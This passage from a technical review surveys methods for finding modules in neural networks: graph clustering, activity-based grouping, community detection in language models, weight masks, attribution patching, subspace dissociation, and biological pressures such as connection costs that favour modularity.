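The wiring can also fail to show that functions are separable. In the tidy greenhouse network, splitting the heater's path from the sprinkler's gives an n-cut of 0. In the version that stores a sum and a difference, the best two-way split has an n-cut of 1, although the functions can still be separated along the right directions in activation space. More generally, rotating a layer's activations and adjusting the weights to compensate can hide a module from any method that groups neurons.

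Even the n-cut of a fixed set of neurons is partly arbitrary. If a neuron turns negative totals into zero, multiplying its incoming weights and its constant by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But it changes the edge strengths and usually the n-cut.

Researchers have to run a network to find out whether its clusters matter to its behaviour. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) did this with two tests in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. One layer at a time, they compared each cluster's neurons with 19 random sets of the same number of neurons from that layer.

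The importance test measured how much silencing a cluster's neurons reduced accuracy. An unusually large number of clusters ranked above the random sets, but the typical cluster often did not. On a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means that a cluster matters as much as an average random set, clusters based on weights averaged 1.21 in one ImageNet classifier and 0.68 in a network trained on CIFAR-10. These results are consistent with a few clusters being essential and many others doing very little.

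The researchers also tested coherence, meaning whether a cluster's neurons respond to related things. They generated an image that excited each group of neurons as strongly as possible, reasoning that neurons with related roles should respond to the same image. Clusters usually did better than random sets on this test, most clearly in the larger networks. However, silencing a cluster almost never harmed the network's performance on some classes of image, such as dogs, unusually more than on others. The neurons within a cluster therefore seem to share visual features without being devoted to particular classes.

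Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022), in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, describe image classifiers as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". That description is generous, because much of the edge strength in the small networks crosses cluster boundaries, and the typical cluster matters little in some of the larger ones. Hod and colleagues claimed less for their tests, which can pick out groups of neurons worth studying but not identify what those groups do.

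### Grouping neurons by activity

A graph can also link neurons by their activity instead of their weights. Hod and colleagues linked neurons whose activations rose and fell together across many images, and the resulting clusters did about as well on their tests as clusters based on weights. But there is more than one way to measure how similar two neurons' activity is, and *Clustering units in neural networks* shows that the choice of measure changes which modules appear.

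Upstream measures compare what drives two neurons, counting them as similar if their activations vary together across inputs or if both are sensitive to the same pixels. Downstream measures compare how the neurons affect the rest of the network, counting them as similar if changing either one shifts the outputs in the same way or if the effect of one on the loss depends on the activation of the other.

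For example, suppose two neurons detect a closed loop in a handwritten digit, but one raises the score for 6 and the other the score for 9. An upstream measure groups them, but a downstream measure may separate them. If a third neuron detects a curved tail and also raises the score for 6, a downstream measure would group it with the first neuron, but an upstream measure would not.

The researchers applied eight such measures to more than 300 networks trained on MNIST, and for each one searched for the grouping with the highest Q. Measures of the same kind mostly produced similar groupings of neurons, but upstream and downstream measures produced very different ones. Training made the upstream and downstream groupings slightly more similar. The networks were small, and MNIST may not have a meaningful modular solution, so a more structured task might produce better agreement.

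The same experiments suggest why dropout makes networks more clusterable. Dropout raised Q sharply while barely changing the number of clusters, because neurons within a cluster became near-copies of one another, which protects the network when dropout silences one of them. The researchers had expected dropout to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. If the same thing happens in the weights, the strong results for dropout in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* may partly reflect redundancy rather than a division of labour.

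### Graphs of language models

Weight graphs work less well for transformers, because their components communicate through the shared residual stream and have few direct connections. Recent work on language models therefore uses graphs based on other kinds of links.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) maps the 144 attention heads of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Two heads share an edge if the analysis selects at least one of three channels between them. The Louvain algorithm, which searches for a grouping with high modularity (Q), divided the 133 heads in the main connected part into five communities, with a Q of 0.283. That value alone is weak evidence of modules, because a search for the best grouping finds a positive Q even in random graphs. A standard approximation for random graphs with the same number of nodes and edges also gives about 0.28.

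In each of ten runs, the algorithm put all five of GPT-2's induction heads in the same community. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. If heads were assigned at random to communities of these sizes, all five would end up together only about 2 times in 1,000. The heads may have been grouped partly because they sit at similar depths, but the result links a community to a known function.

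Louvain can produce different groupings on different runs, so a single run may mislead. In the GPT-2 analysis, the other nine groupings averaged 0.84 agreement with the first, where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) deals with this instability by running the algorithm 100 times and grouping the nodes that most often end up together.

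Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran the largest search of this kind in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated how much each feed-forward neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, influenced the next token. The estimate multiplies a neuron's activation by the effect of a small change in that activation, so it uses both upstream and downstream information. They kept the five most influential neurons in each layer, linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and searched the resulting graph for communities.

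They then tested the communities on new prompts. A community passed if silencing it clearly changed the prediction (necessity) and if the prediction survived when they silenced the other feed-forward neurons in the same layers (sufficiency). They spared a few "always on" neurons, which ranked among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts. Communities of up to 128 neurons passed for at least one layer on 10.3% of prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. A pass applies only to what those layers contributed, since the other attention heads and layers kept running.

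One community of six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Silencing all six usually changed the prediction drastically. Keeping only those six and four "always on" neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, largely preserved it. In a follow-up test with the rest of those layers silenced, removing any one of the six made almost no difference. Testing them one at a time would therefore have been misleading, as Béna and Goodman warned.

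Most of the communities do fairly simple things. In one sample, another language model labeled about 62% of the communities as completing common phrases or adjusting the probability of particular tokens, and under 4% as retrieving information or computing something, though these labels may be inaccurate. The search may have missed more complex modules, because it looks only at the last position in each prompt and each run of the clustering assigns every neuron to a single community. If a neuron takes part in several mechanisms, the algorithm may therefore break up groups that work together.

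## Finding modules by function: neurons and subspaces

Researchers can start with a function, such as addition or subject-verb agreement, and search the network for the parts that perform it. Methods based on wiring or activity instead find a group of neurons first and then test whether it has a function. The results of a search by function depend on whether researchers look for weights, neurons or directions in activation space.

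### Learned weight masks

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, searched for modules made of weights rather than neurons. They argued that a neuron can do little more than carry signals, because two computations may pass through it but use different weights. A method that sorts neurons would count that neuron as shared, even though the computations are separate.

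Their method freezes the weights of a trained network and gives each weight a switch. The switch has an adjustable number, l, and is on with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−l)),

which starts at 0.9. For each batch of examples from the chosen task, a program sets the switches at random according to these probabilities, removes the weights whose switches are off, and measures the loss. Gradient descent then adjusts the switches and leaves the weights alone. (An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so the calculation uses a smooth substitute.) A penalty proportional to the sum of all the l's pushes every switch towards off, so a weight tends to survive only if the task needs it. The surviving weights, those with a final probability above one half, form the mask. The switches can't rescale a weight, because that might turn the network into one that computes something else.

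The researchers tested a mask by running the remaining weights on the chosen task and on another one. They also inverted the mask, which removes only the module. If the network can still do the other task, that task did not need the module. This second test works only when the two tasks use entirely separate weights.

Csordás and colleagues tested whether networks use different weights for different functions, and whether they reuse the same weights wherever the same function is needed. For the first test, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input specified which to perform. The masks for the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, which suggests some specialisation. The separation varied with the type of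 network. When the mask for one operation was in place and the input specified the other, a plain feed-forward network tended to perform the mask's operation. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, tended to give invalid answers, so its two operations were probably less separate.

To test reuse, the researchers trained networks to calculate a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. One set of weights could have served both. But in the LSTM, the mask for the first sum gave 100% accuracy on that sum and 1% on the second, no better than guessing. The inverted mask gave 2% on the first and 100% on the second, so the network had learned addition twice. The feed-forward network did much the same, even though it received the two pairs one at a time and so could have used the same weights for both.

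This is an almost perfect double dissociation between two copies of one function. A double dissociation can therefore show that two tasks use separate parts without showing that those parts perform different functions.

Csordás and colleagues concluded that weight sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the operations were. To reuse an operation, a network must use the same weights both to send data to the right place and to transform it. However, *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* describes networks trained on several tasks as reusing computational components. These findings may be compatible, since tasks in such experiments often share inputs and outputs.

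The masks revealed a related problem in networks trained on SCAN, a set of text commands for testing whether a network can combine familiar instructions in new ways. The networks had learned weights specific to particular combinations of commands, although the same rules governed all of them. In image classifiers, the researchers found weights whose removal sharply reduced accuracy on a single class. Hod and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no clusters with such an effect. Both results can be true because a search aimed at one class can pick out scattered weights that no clustering algorithm would group together.

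However, choosing which of many thousands of weights to delete is itself a kind of training. A mask that performs a task shows that the network contains a set of weights able to do it. If removing those weights harms performance on the task, that is better evidence that the full network relies on them.

### Lesions in networks with several tasks

Ablation, which neuroscientists call lesioning, needs no training. There are too many possible groups of neurons to test them all, so researchers usually choose which groups to test based on the neurons' activity.

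Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019) did this in *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, which studied recurrent networks trained on 20 small tasks. For each neuron and each pair of tasks, A and B, they calculated

(variance in A − variance in B) / (variance in A + variance in B),

where the variance measures how much the neuron's activity changes from trial to trial within a task. A neuron with a variance of 9 in task A and 1 in task B scores 0.8, and a neuron that varies equally in both scores 0.

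In networks whose neurons used softplus, a smooth version of the function that turns negative inputs into zero, many neurons specialised in particular tasks. Silencing a group of them damaged some tasks much more than others. Networks that used tanh, which squeezes every input into the range from −1 to 1, had no such clear groups. Yang and colleagues suggested analysing these networks through their overall patterns of activity instead.

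Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) studied image networks in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*. According to *A tale of two lexica*, they trained two networks with the same architecture, one on faces and one on objects, and each did worse on the other's task. This shows that the two tasks favour different features. To find out whether a single network would separate those features, they also trained networks on both tasks. Han and colleagues describe these networks as splitting into one subnetwork for faces and another for objects.

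### Attribution patching

A large language model has more than a million neurons in its feed-forward layers, so lesioning them one at a time would take too long. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every neuron at once. It starts with two prompts that differ in one detail and have different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The researcher runs the model on both prompts and records each neuron's activation. The next step is to calculate the gradient of the model's preference for "are" over "is", which measures how much a slight increase in a neuron's activation would raise that preference. Each neuron's score is

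(activation on the original prompt − activation on the alternative) × gradient.

The table gives invented values for three neurons.

| Neuron | Original | Alternative | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to plurals and affects the verb | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Responds to plurals but has no effect on the verb | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Affects the verb but ignores plurals | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

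Only the first neuron scores above zero, because it both registers the difference and influences the answer.

The score assumes that a large change in activation has the same effect as many small ones added together. It can be wrong when one neuron backs up another, and so can the result of ablating one part at a time. If either of two active neurons is enough to make the model choose "are", a slight change in one makes no difference, so a gradient measured on the original prompt gives both a score of zero. Researchers therefore use attribution patching to find candidates and then check them by ablating them.

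### Forty-six tasks in six language models

Han and colleagues applied this method to six open models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Their 46 tasks covered four domains, each associated with a different network in the human brain. Eight tasks tested language, 20 tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine tested physical reasoning and nine tested social reasoning. A physical question might ask whether charcoal absorbs or reflects a flashlight's beam, and a social one might ask how Ali feels after winning a competition. The researchers used a task only if the model answered both versions correctly in at least 60% of the task's pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

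One study scored every feed-forward neuron at the last position before the answer and listed the top 0.1% for each task, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the model. The overlap between two tasks was the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

As a share of a single task's list, the overlap is roughly 23% for two tasks in the same domain and roughly 6% for two tasks in different domains, compared with about 0.1% for random lists of this size. Tasks in different domains therefore share far more neurons than chance would predict, but even two tasks in the same domain typically share less than half of their listed neurons.

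Even so, the pattern of overlaps follows the four domains closely. A clustering algorithm sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap, and these groups matched the researchers' domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

The ablation test disturbed the neurons listed for one task while the model performed another. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 when they were in different domains. The table breaks down these averages by domain and gives the overlaps for each. The last column shows the drop in accuracy on a domain's tasks from ablating neurons listed for other domains.

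| Domain | Overlap within | Overlap across | Drop on own domain | Drop on other domains | Drop from others' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The headline figure mostly reflects formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. If each domain counts equally, the average drop within domains is 19.1 points. Language is the most clearly separated domain. The case for a separate social domain is weak, since ablating neurons from other domains does almost half as much damage to social tasks as ablating neurons from other social tasks. Neither comparison for social reasoning reached statistical significance (p = 0.074 and p = 0.146).

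The comparison with the brain is also partly a hypothesis, because Han and colleagues assigned tasks to domains by the general kind of thinking involved. They note that many of the tasks have not been directly tested in brain studies.

Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template. The groups might therefore reflect wording rather than reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this by clustering the tasks by how similar their prompts were. Agreement with the four domains was well below 0.78 for every measure of similarity: 0.39 for a model that compares the meanings of sentences, 0.36 for averaged word vectors, 0.12 for weighted word counts and 0.04 for the starting vectors of one of the six models.

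They also used regressions to predict the overlap between two tasks from how similar their prompts were and whether they shared a domain. Sharing a domain still mattered whichever similarity measure they used, but its coefficient was only 0.14 when they measured similarity with the sentence-meaning model, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the cruder measures. Similarity of meaning may therefore explain a good part of the pattern, though not all of it.

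As a further control, the researchers ran the same analysis on the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters). It answered both versions correctly on 77% of language pairs but only 3% to 9% of reasoning pairs. The reasoning scores were worse than chance because the model tended to give the same answer to both versions. Overlap within domains was 2.67 times the overlap across them. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57, which was borderline significant (p = 0.05). Han and colleagues inferred that the divisions among kinds of reasoning appear only in models that can solve the tasks.

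The control is evidence against shared vocabulary alone creating the groups, because GPT-2 received the same words. It is weaker evidence about how modules relate to ability, because GPT-2 is about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models. If a model responds to both versions of a question in the same way, attribution patching has little to detect, however the model is organised.

### What a thin slice of neurons can show

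The result depends on how many neurons the lists include. In the table, the overlaps are averages over all six models, but the accuracy drops, in percentage points, are for Qwen2.5-32B alone.

| Neurons listed | Overlap within | Overlap across | Drop within | Drop across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
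| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

In the top 5% of neurons, tasks from different domains overlap almost as much as tasks from the same domain. Longer lists overlap more by chance, but random lists of this length would overlap by only about 2.6%. The network seems to have a small number of highly specialised neurons and a much larger population that many kinds of task share. This differs from a brain in which whole regions serve separate functions, and looking only at the top 0.1% would miss most of the shared neurons.

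The size of the damage also depends on the method of ablation. The main experiment replaced activations with values from a prompt with a different correct answer, which pushed the model towards that answer. Replacing activations with their average removes information without this push. In Qwen2.5-32B, averaging reduced the drop within domains from 32.9 points to 8.0 for formal reasoning, from 19.6 to 6.2 for language, from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning and from 5.6 to 1.9 for social reasoning. The damage was still greater within domains than across them. But the model lost only about two points in physical and social reasoning, so it can do most of this reasoning without the information in these neurons, even though they carry a strong signal about the answer.

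The scores also cover only feed-forward neurons at the last position of the prompt, so they leave out attention heads and neurons that matter at earlier positions. Some of the listed neurons may only raise the probability of certain kinds of answer. Most arithmetic tasks end in a number, so neurons that make numbers more likely could appear on many of their lists without doing any arithmetic. Testing a physical question with a numerical answer would help to distinguish these neurons from ones that do arithmetic.

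In an example of free writing, Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car for several days would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they silenced the top 5% of language neurons, the model made grammatical errors but still got the physics right. Silencing the top 5% of physical-reasoning neurons led to wrong conclusions, with the grammar intact. This fits the other results, though it is a single question and the ablation removed 50 times as many neurons as the main experiment.

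The experiments provide evidence of functional specialisation, but none measures whether a domain's neurons interact mainly with each other, as neurons in a module would. Neurons from all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers.

### Modules that cannot overlap

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang and colleagues (2023) chose functions in advance, gave transformers inputs designed to draw on different ones, and found neurons responsible for distinct functions. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argued that nobody knows in advance which functions a model keeps separate, and noted that earlier searches had found sets of neurons that overlapped considerably.

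Their alternative sorts neurons and texts at the same time. It begins with a table that has a row for each neuron and a column for each text, and records how strongly the neuron responds to the text relative to its usual level. The algorithm divides the rows into K groups and the columns into K groups, and pairs each group of neurons with a group of texts. A pair forms a block in the table, and a good division puts high activity in the blocks. The score to maximise is

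average activity in the blocks × K / (1/n₁ + … + 1/n_K),

where n₁ to n_K are the numbers of entries in the blocks. The second factor favours blocks of similar size. Two blocks of 50 entries give 50, whereas blocks of 98 and 2 give about 4. Starting from a rough grouping, the algorithm moves each neuron in turn to the group that gives the highest score, does the same for each text, and repeats both steps until no move helps.

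Yu and colleagues applied this to versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. With five modules in the 3-billion-parameter model, their method scored 56.9, compared with 34.6 for the best of five standard clustering methods. They also report that their modules capture more meaningful topics.

The higher score shows that the algorithm maximises the score well, but it isn't evidence of whether Qwen2.5 really has five modules. The modules don't overlap because the method assigns every neuron to exactly one of them, and it would do the same in a network with no division of labour. Yu and colleagues present this rule as a simplification that captures each neuron's main function. A neuron can also be highly active on a text without affecting the model's output. Stronger evidence would come from silencing each module and looking for double dissociations, or from comparing the scores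 with those for shuffled activity.

### From neurons to subspaces

All of these methods divide a network into neurons or weights. Saha and colleagues divide it into subspaces instead. They define three levels of modularity, which differ in how a researcher may transform a layer's activations before dividing them.

The transformation multiplies the activation vector h by a matrix Q to give z = Qh. One block of z is meant to serve function A, another to serve function B, and the rest holds everything else. At the strictest level, Q is a permutation, which only reorders the neurons. At the second, Q is orthogonal, so it can rotate the space but not distort it. At the third, Q is any invertible linear map, so it can also stretch the space and change the angles between directions, within a limit on how uneven the stretching can be. Each level includes the one before it, because reordering never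 distorts the space and a rotation is always invertible.

The tidy greenhouse network from the first section is modular at the strictest level, because one neuron holds the temperature, t, and another holds the moisture, m. The network that stores t + m and t − m needs a rotation to separate the two variables. A third version, whose neurons store t and t + m, needs a more general map. Its heater reads the first neuron, and its sprinkler reads the second minus the first. An increase of 1 in t changes the activations by (1, 1), and an increase of 1 in m changes them by (0, 1). These directions are not at right angles, so no rotation can align each with its own neuron.

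A linear map can separate t and m by keeping the first number and subtracting it from the second. For t = 3 and m = 7, this turns (3, 10) into (3, 7). Setting the 3 to zero and reversing the map gives activations of (0, 7), so the heater gets 0 and the sprinkler still gets 7. Setting the 7 to zero instead gives activations of (3, 3), so the heater still gets 3 and the sprinkler gets 0.

In recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues trained Q so that a simple readout could produce the correct output for task A from the first block alone, and another could do the same for task B from the second. They then ran the network on new trials. At every time step they applied Q, set one block to zero, reversed the map and let the network continue. Their dissociation index is

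smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop,

with negative results counted as zero.

In one example, ten networks with tanh neurons each received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a signal indicating which to report. Intact, they averaged 87.2% accuracy on both. Ablating the motion block reduced accuracy to 50.8% for motion and 83.6% for colour. Ablating the colour block reduced it to 55.8% for colour and 84.6% for motion. The index is the smaller intended drop (31.4 points) minus the larger unintended drop (3.6 points), or about 0.28. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so ablation should not lower accuracy by much more than 37 points, and the index should not go much above 0.37. Only a general linear map gave an index as high as 0.28, while reordering and rotation both gave one near zero.

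Saha and colleagues used their 256-neuron, eleven-task networks to revisit the contrast Yang and colleagues had found between softplus and tanh. They tried to separate two tasks that share no computation. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other, it reports the stronger of two stimuli.

| Division | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons chosen by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
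| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for a better way to assign whole neurons raised the tanh figure only to 0.08. The two functions are separable in both kinds of network, but in tanh networks they can't be separated by assigning whole neurons to each function. In the softplus networks, the linear map did slightly worse than the rotation, although the best linear map can't be worse than the best rotation. Training evidently does not always find the best map, so a low index could mean that the search failed.

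Tasks with shared computation did not separate. Two further tests each paired a task that compared two stimuli with a variant of it. One variant added a delay between the stimuli, and the other required the network to ignore some of them. The best index in either test was 0.05 for softplus and 0.00 for tanh.

### Retrieval in place of ablation

Large image and language models have no single accuracy figure for "style" or "syntax", so Saha and colleagues instead trained Q on matched examples. Pictures of the same scene in different artistic styles had to be close together in the content block, and pictures of different scenes in the same style had to be close together in the style block.

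They tested the blocks by retrieval. For each of 10,000 new images, they found the 99 nearest neighbours in each block and counted how many shared its style or content. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, neighbours in the style block shared the image's style 1.1 times as often as neighbours in the content block when Q could only reorder neurons. The ratio rose to 7.2 with a rotation and 16.1 with a general linear map. The corresponding ratios for content were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. Most other image models showed a similar progression, but in the ResNet family, an older design, even a linear map barely separated style from content.

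For language, the researchers used GPT-2 XL and two small Pythia models, none with more than 1.5 billion parameters. A sentence's match for meaning was a paraphrase, and its match for syntax was a sentence with the same grammatical template but different words. The researchers measured how much worse the wrong block was than the right one at finding the matching sentence, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the wrong block never found it). For the single nearest neighbour in GPT-2 XL, reordering gave 0.00 for both syntax and meaning, rotation gave 0.85 for syntax and 0.48 for meaning, and a linear map gave 0.95 and 0.79.

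The retrieval results show that information about syntax and meaning occupies different subspaces, but not that the model uses those subspaces separately. In the motion-and-colour experiment, being able to read information from a direction didn't mean that the recurrent networks depended on that direction. One direction predicted the motion evidence well and another predicted the colour evidence well, but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Another weakness of the language results is that they use an average over all the tokens in a sentence, which GPT-2 XL never computes when it predicts the next word.

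### Separations that the network may not use

Saha and colleagues ran several controls to test whether a flexible map would separate any two functions it was trained to separate. In the motion-and-colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.26 in this analysis, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled targets. In Swin-Base, training on shuffled labels for content and style also failed to separate anything. An attempt to separate the content of pictures of handwritten digits from the digit shown failed too, which was expected because the content determines the digit.

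The controls make it unlikely that the maps create a separation themselves, but a map could still rely on information that the network holds and never uses. Suppose we add two neurons to the greenhouse network whose one working neuron stores 10t + m, with a digit for each device. The new neurons hold copies of t and m, but nothing downstream uses them. For readings of t = 3 and m = 7, the three activations are 37, 3 and 7.

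An invertible linear map can use the two copies as its blocks and the working neuron minus 10 times the first copy minus the second as the remainder, which is always zero. Setting the first block to zero and reversing the map changes the working neuron from 37 to 7, so the heater gets 0 and the sprinkler gets 7. Setting the second block to zero instead changes it to 30, so the heater gets 3 and the sprinkler gets 0. The dissociation is perfect, but the intervention created it by using the idle copies to calculate what to subtract from the working neuron. Random maps and maps trained on shuffled targets would generally fail here too, so the learned map would pass both controls.

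Nothing suggests that the recurrent networks contain such idle copies, but the way the researchers chose their maps slightly increases the risk. During training, they periodically estimated how much each map's ablations would impair the intended tasks and kept the version with the largest effect. This favours maps that appear to separate the functions, although the final scores come from new trials.

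Rotations are less vulnerable to the problem because they must subtract activity along the same directions they read it from. The tanh result of 0.37 is therefore safer than the 0.47 from a general linear map, and the motion-and-colour result is the most vulnerable because it depends entirely on general linear maps. In the invented greenhouse, silencing the two copies but not the working neuron would reveal the mistake, because neither device would react. For language models, researchers could start with a simpler test, removing the syntax subspace while the model is writing and checking whether the text loses its grammar but keeps its meaning.

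## What makes a network become modular

Researchers find modules in some trained networks but hardly any in others. An ordinary loss doesn't reward modularity, and most possible solutions to a task aren't modular, so something else has to push training towards those that are. Several such pressures have been tested, mostly ones borrowed from biology and mostly in small networks.

### Goals that share their parts

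In 2005, the biologists Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that modules evolve when goals keep changing but are always built from the same sub-problems. They called these modularly varying goals. They simulated evolution instead of using gradient descent. Their program made random changes to a population of networks and copied the best-performing ones most often.

One of the tasks uses an artificial retina of eight pixels. Each half, left and right, has certain patterns that count as an object. One goal is to detect whether both halves contain an object, and the other is to detect whether at least one does.

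Suppose one neuron outputs 1 if there is an object on the left and −1 if not, and another neuron does the same for the right. The output neuron adds the two numbers and a constant, and outputs yes if the total is at least zero. With a constant of −1, it outputs yes only when both objects are present, and with a constant of 0, it outputs yes when at least one is. Switching between these goals requires changing only one number in this modular network, whereas a network that mixes pixels from both halves may need changes to many weights.

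According to *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013), simulations with varying goals produced modular networks, while fixed goals produced non-modular networks that adapted more slowly to new goals. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) studies this effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model also suggests why varying goals speed up evolution.

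A simple invented example shows how varying goals can select a modular solution. A neuron has weights a and b on its two inputs. The first goal is to output 1 when the inputs are (1, 1), which requires a + b = 1. Starting from zero, the shortest route to weights that meet this goal leads to (0.5, 0.5), which uses both inputs. The second goal is to output 1 when the inputs are (1, −1), which requires a − b = 1. The shortest route from (0.5, 0.5) to weights that meet this goal leads to (1, 0), which ignores the second input. Infinitely many weights meet each goal, but (1, 0) is the only pair that meets both.

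The goals don't necessarily have to change over time, because the neuron would reach the same weights if it had to meet both goals at once. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) makes a related argument about networks of genes, where one set of genes has to produce different patterns of activity in different parts of a body. If it must gain new patterns while keeping the old ones, modules stop the patterns from interfering with each other. This account doesn't require a changing environment, which is an advantage because, as Clune and colleagues point out, it is unclear how many natural environments change in a modular way, or whether they change often enough.

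### A cost on connections

Clune and colleagues tested a different cause, the pressure to save material and energy. Brain connections take both to build and maintain, and neuroscientists since Santiago Ramón y Cajal in 1899 have suggested that saving them might produce modules as a side effect.

The researchers evolved populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations on the retina task, with the fixed goal of detecting objects on both sides. In one condition, selection depended only on correct answers. In the other, it also favoured networks with a lower connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Selection took this cost into account only 25% of the time, so performance mattered more. Each condition had 50 runs. To test adaptation, the researchers took networks that performed perfectly on one goal and switched them to the other.

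| Result | Performance only | Performance and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

A separate search found networks with perfect accuracy at many combinations of connection penalty and modularity, so selection for accuracy alone would not favor modular ones. But the perfect networks with the lowest penalties were all highly modular. Modularity also emerged when the penalty depended only on the number of connections, and when the positions of the inputs were shuffled. Making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one did not produce modules, so modularity required selection against connections.

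Lower connection costs explain part of the rise in Q, whatever the task. Even among randomly generated networks that could not do the task, those with lower connection costs tended to have a higher Q. Adding a connection cost also raised Q on a task with no separate parts, detecting whether any four of the eight pixels were on, although Q stayed lower than on the ordinary retina task. The split between left and right inputs is better evidence than Q that the modules have their own jobs, as is the finding that 39% of runs with a connection cost, and none without, contained a pair of neurons that solved the left and right sub-problems perfectly.

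With a fixed goal, a connection cost produced about as much modularity as varying goals did at their most effective, and combining the cost with varying goals produced more than either alone. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that a connection cost also led networks to arrange their modules in a hierarchy. Without the cost, hierarchies did not evolve even when the task was hierarchical.

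All these networks evolved by mutation and selection, so the results may not carry over to gradient descent. Clune and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment in which a preference for short connections made networks more modular as they learned, but a later study failed to reproduce this with other learning algorithms.

### Limits on activity

In a third explanation, modularity comes from two constraints on neurons' activity. Activations can't be negative, and the network keeps them as small as it can. The first constraint holds for biological firing rates and for artificial neurons that output zero when their total input is negative. The second resembles a limit on energy use.

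The greenhouse network from the first section shows why the combination matters. In the tidy version, one neuron holds the temperature t and the other holds the moisture m, each from 0 to 9. If every pair of readings is equally common, the network's activity energy, which is the average sum of the squared activations, is 57.

In the sum-and-difference version, t − m can be as low as −9, so the neuron that holds it needs a constant of 9 to stay at or above zero. The two activations are

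(t + m)/√2 and (t − m + 9)/√2,

where dividing by √2 keeps the readout weights as strong as in the tidy version. The average energy is now 97.5. Both versions carry the same information, but mixing costs 71% more because the constant has to cover the worst combination of two variables instead of the worst value of one.

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved that among linear representations of independent variables that meet their conditions, those with the lowest energy have neurons that each respond to at most one variable. A second theorem extends this to networks that receive only mixtures of the variables. It didn't hold as first published, and the corrected version adds assumptions, including that the activations are a linear function of the variables.

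One set of experiments used gradient descent to train small linear networks on mixtures of six independent variables, with penalties on negative activations, activity and weights. The networks developed a separate sub-network for each variable, but removing any one of the three penalties left the variables mixed. Deeper networks also separated the variables, but when the inputs were a nonlinear function of the variables, only the later layers did so.

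Independence turns out to be a stronger condition than necessary. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, derived the exact condition for linear networks that reconstruct their inputs with the least energy and have more neurons than variables. For two variables s₁ and s₂, measured from their averages, each gets its own neurons if and only if

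(min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))² + 2w₁w₂ × average(s₁s₂) > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

for every pair of non-zero weights w₁ and w₂. (The sign of each variable is chosen so that its minimum is no further from the average than its maximum.) The minima are taken over the data. The left side reflects the constant that a mixed neuron needs, with a correction for correlation, and the right side reflects the constants that two separate neurons need.

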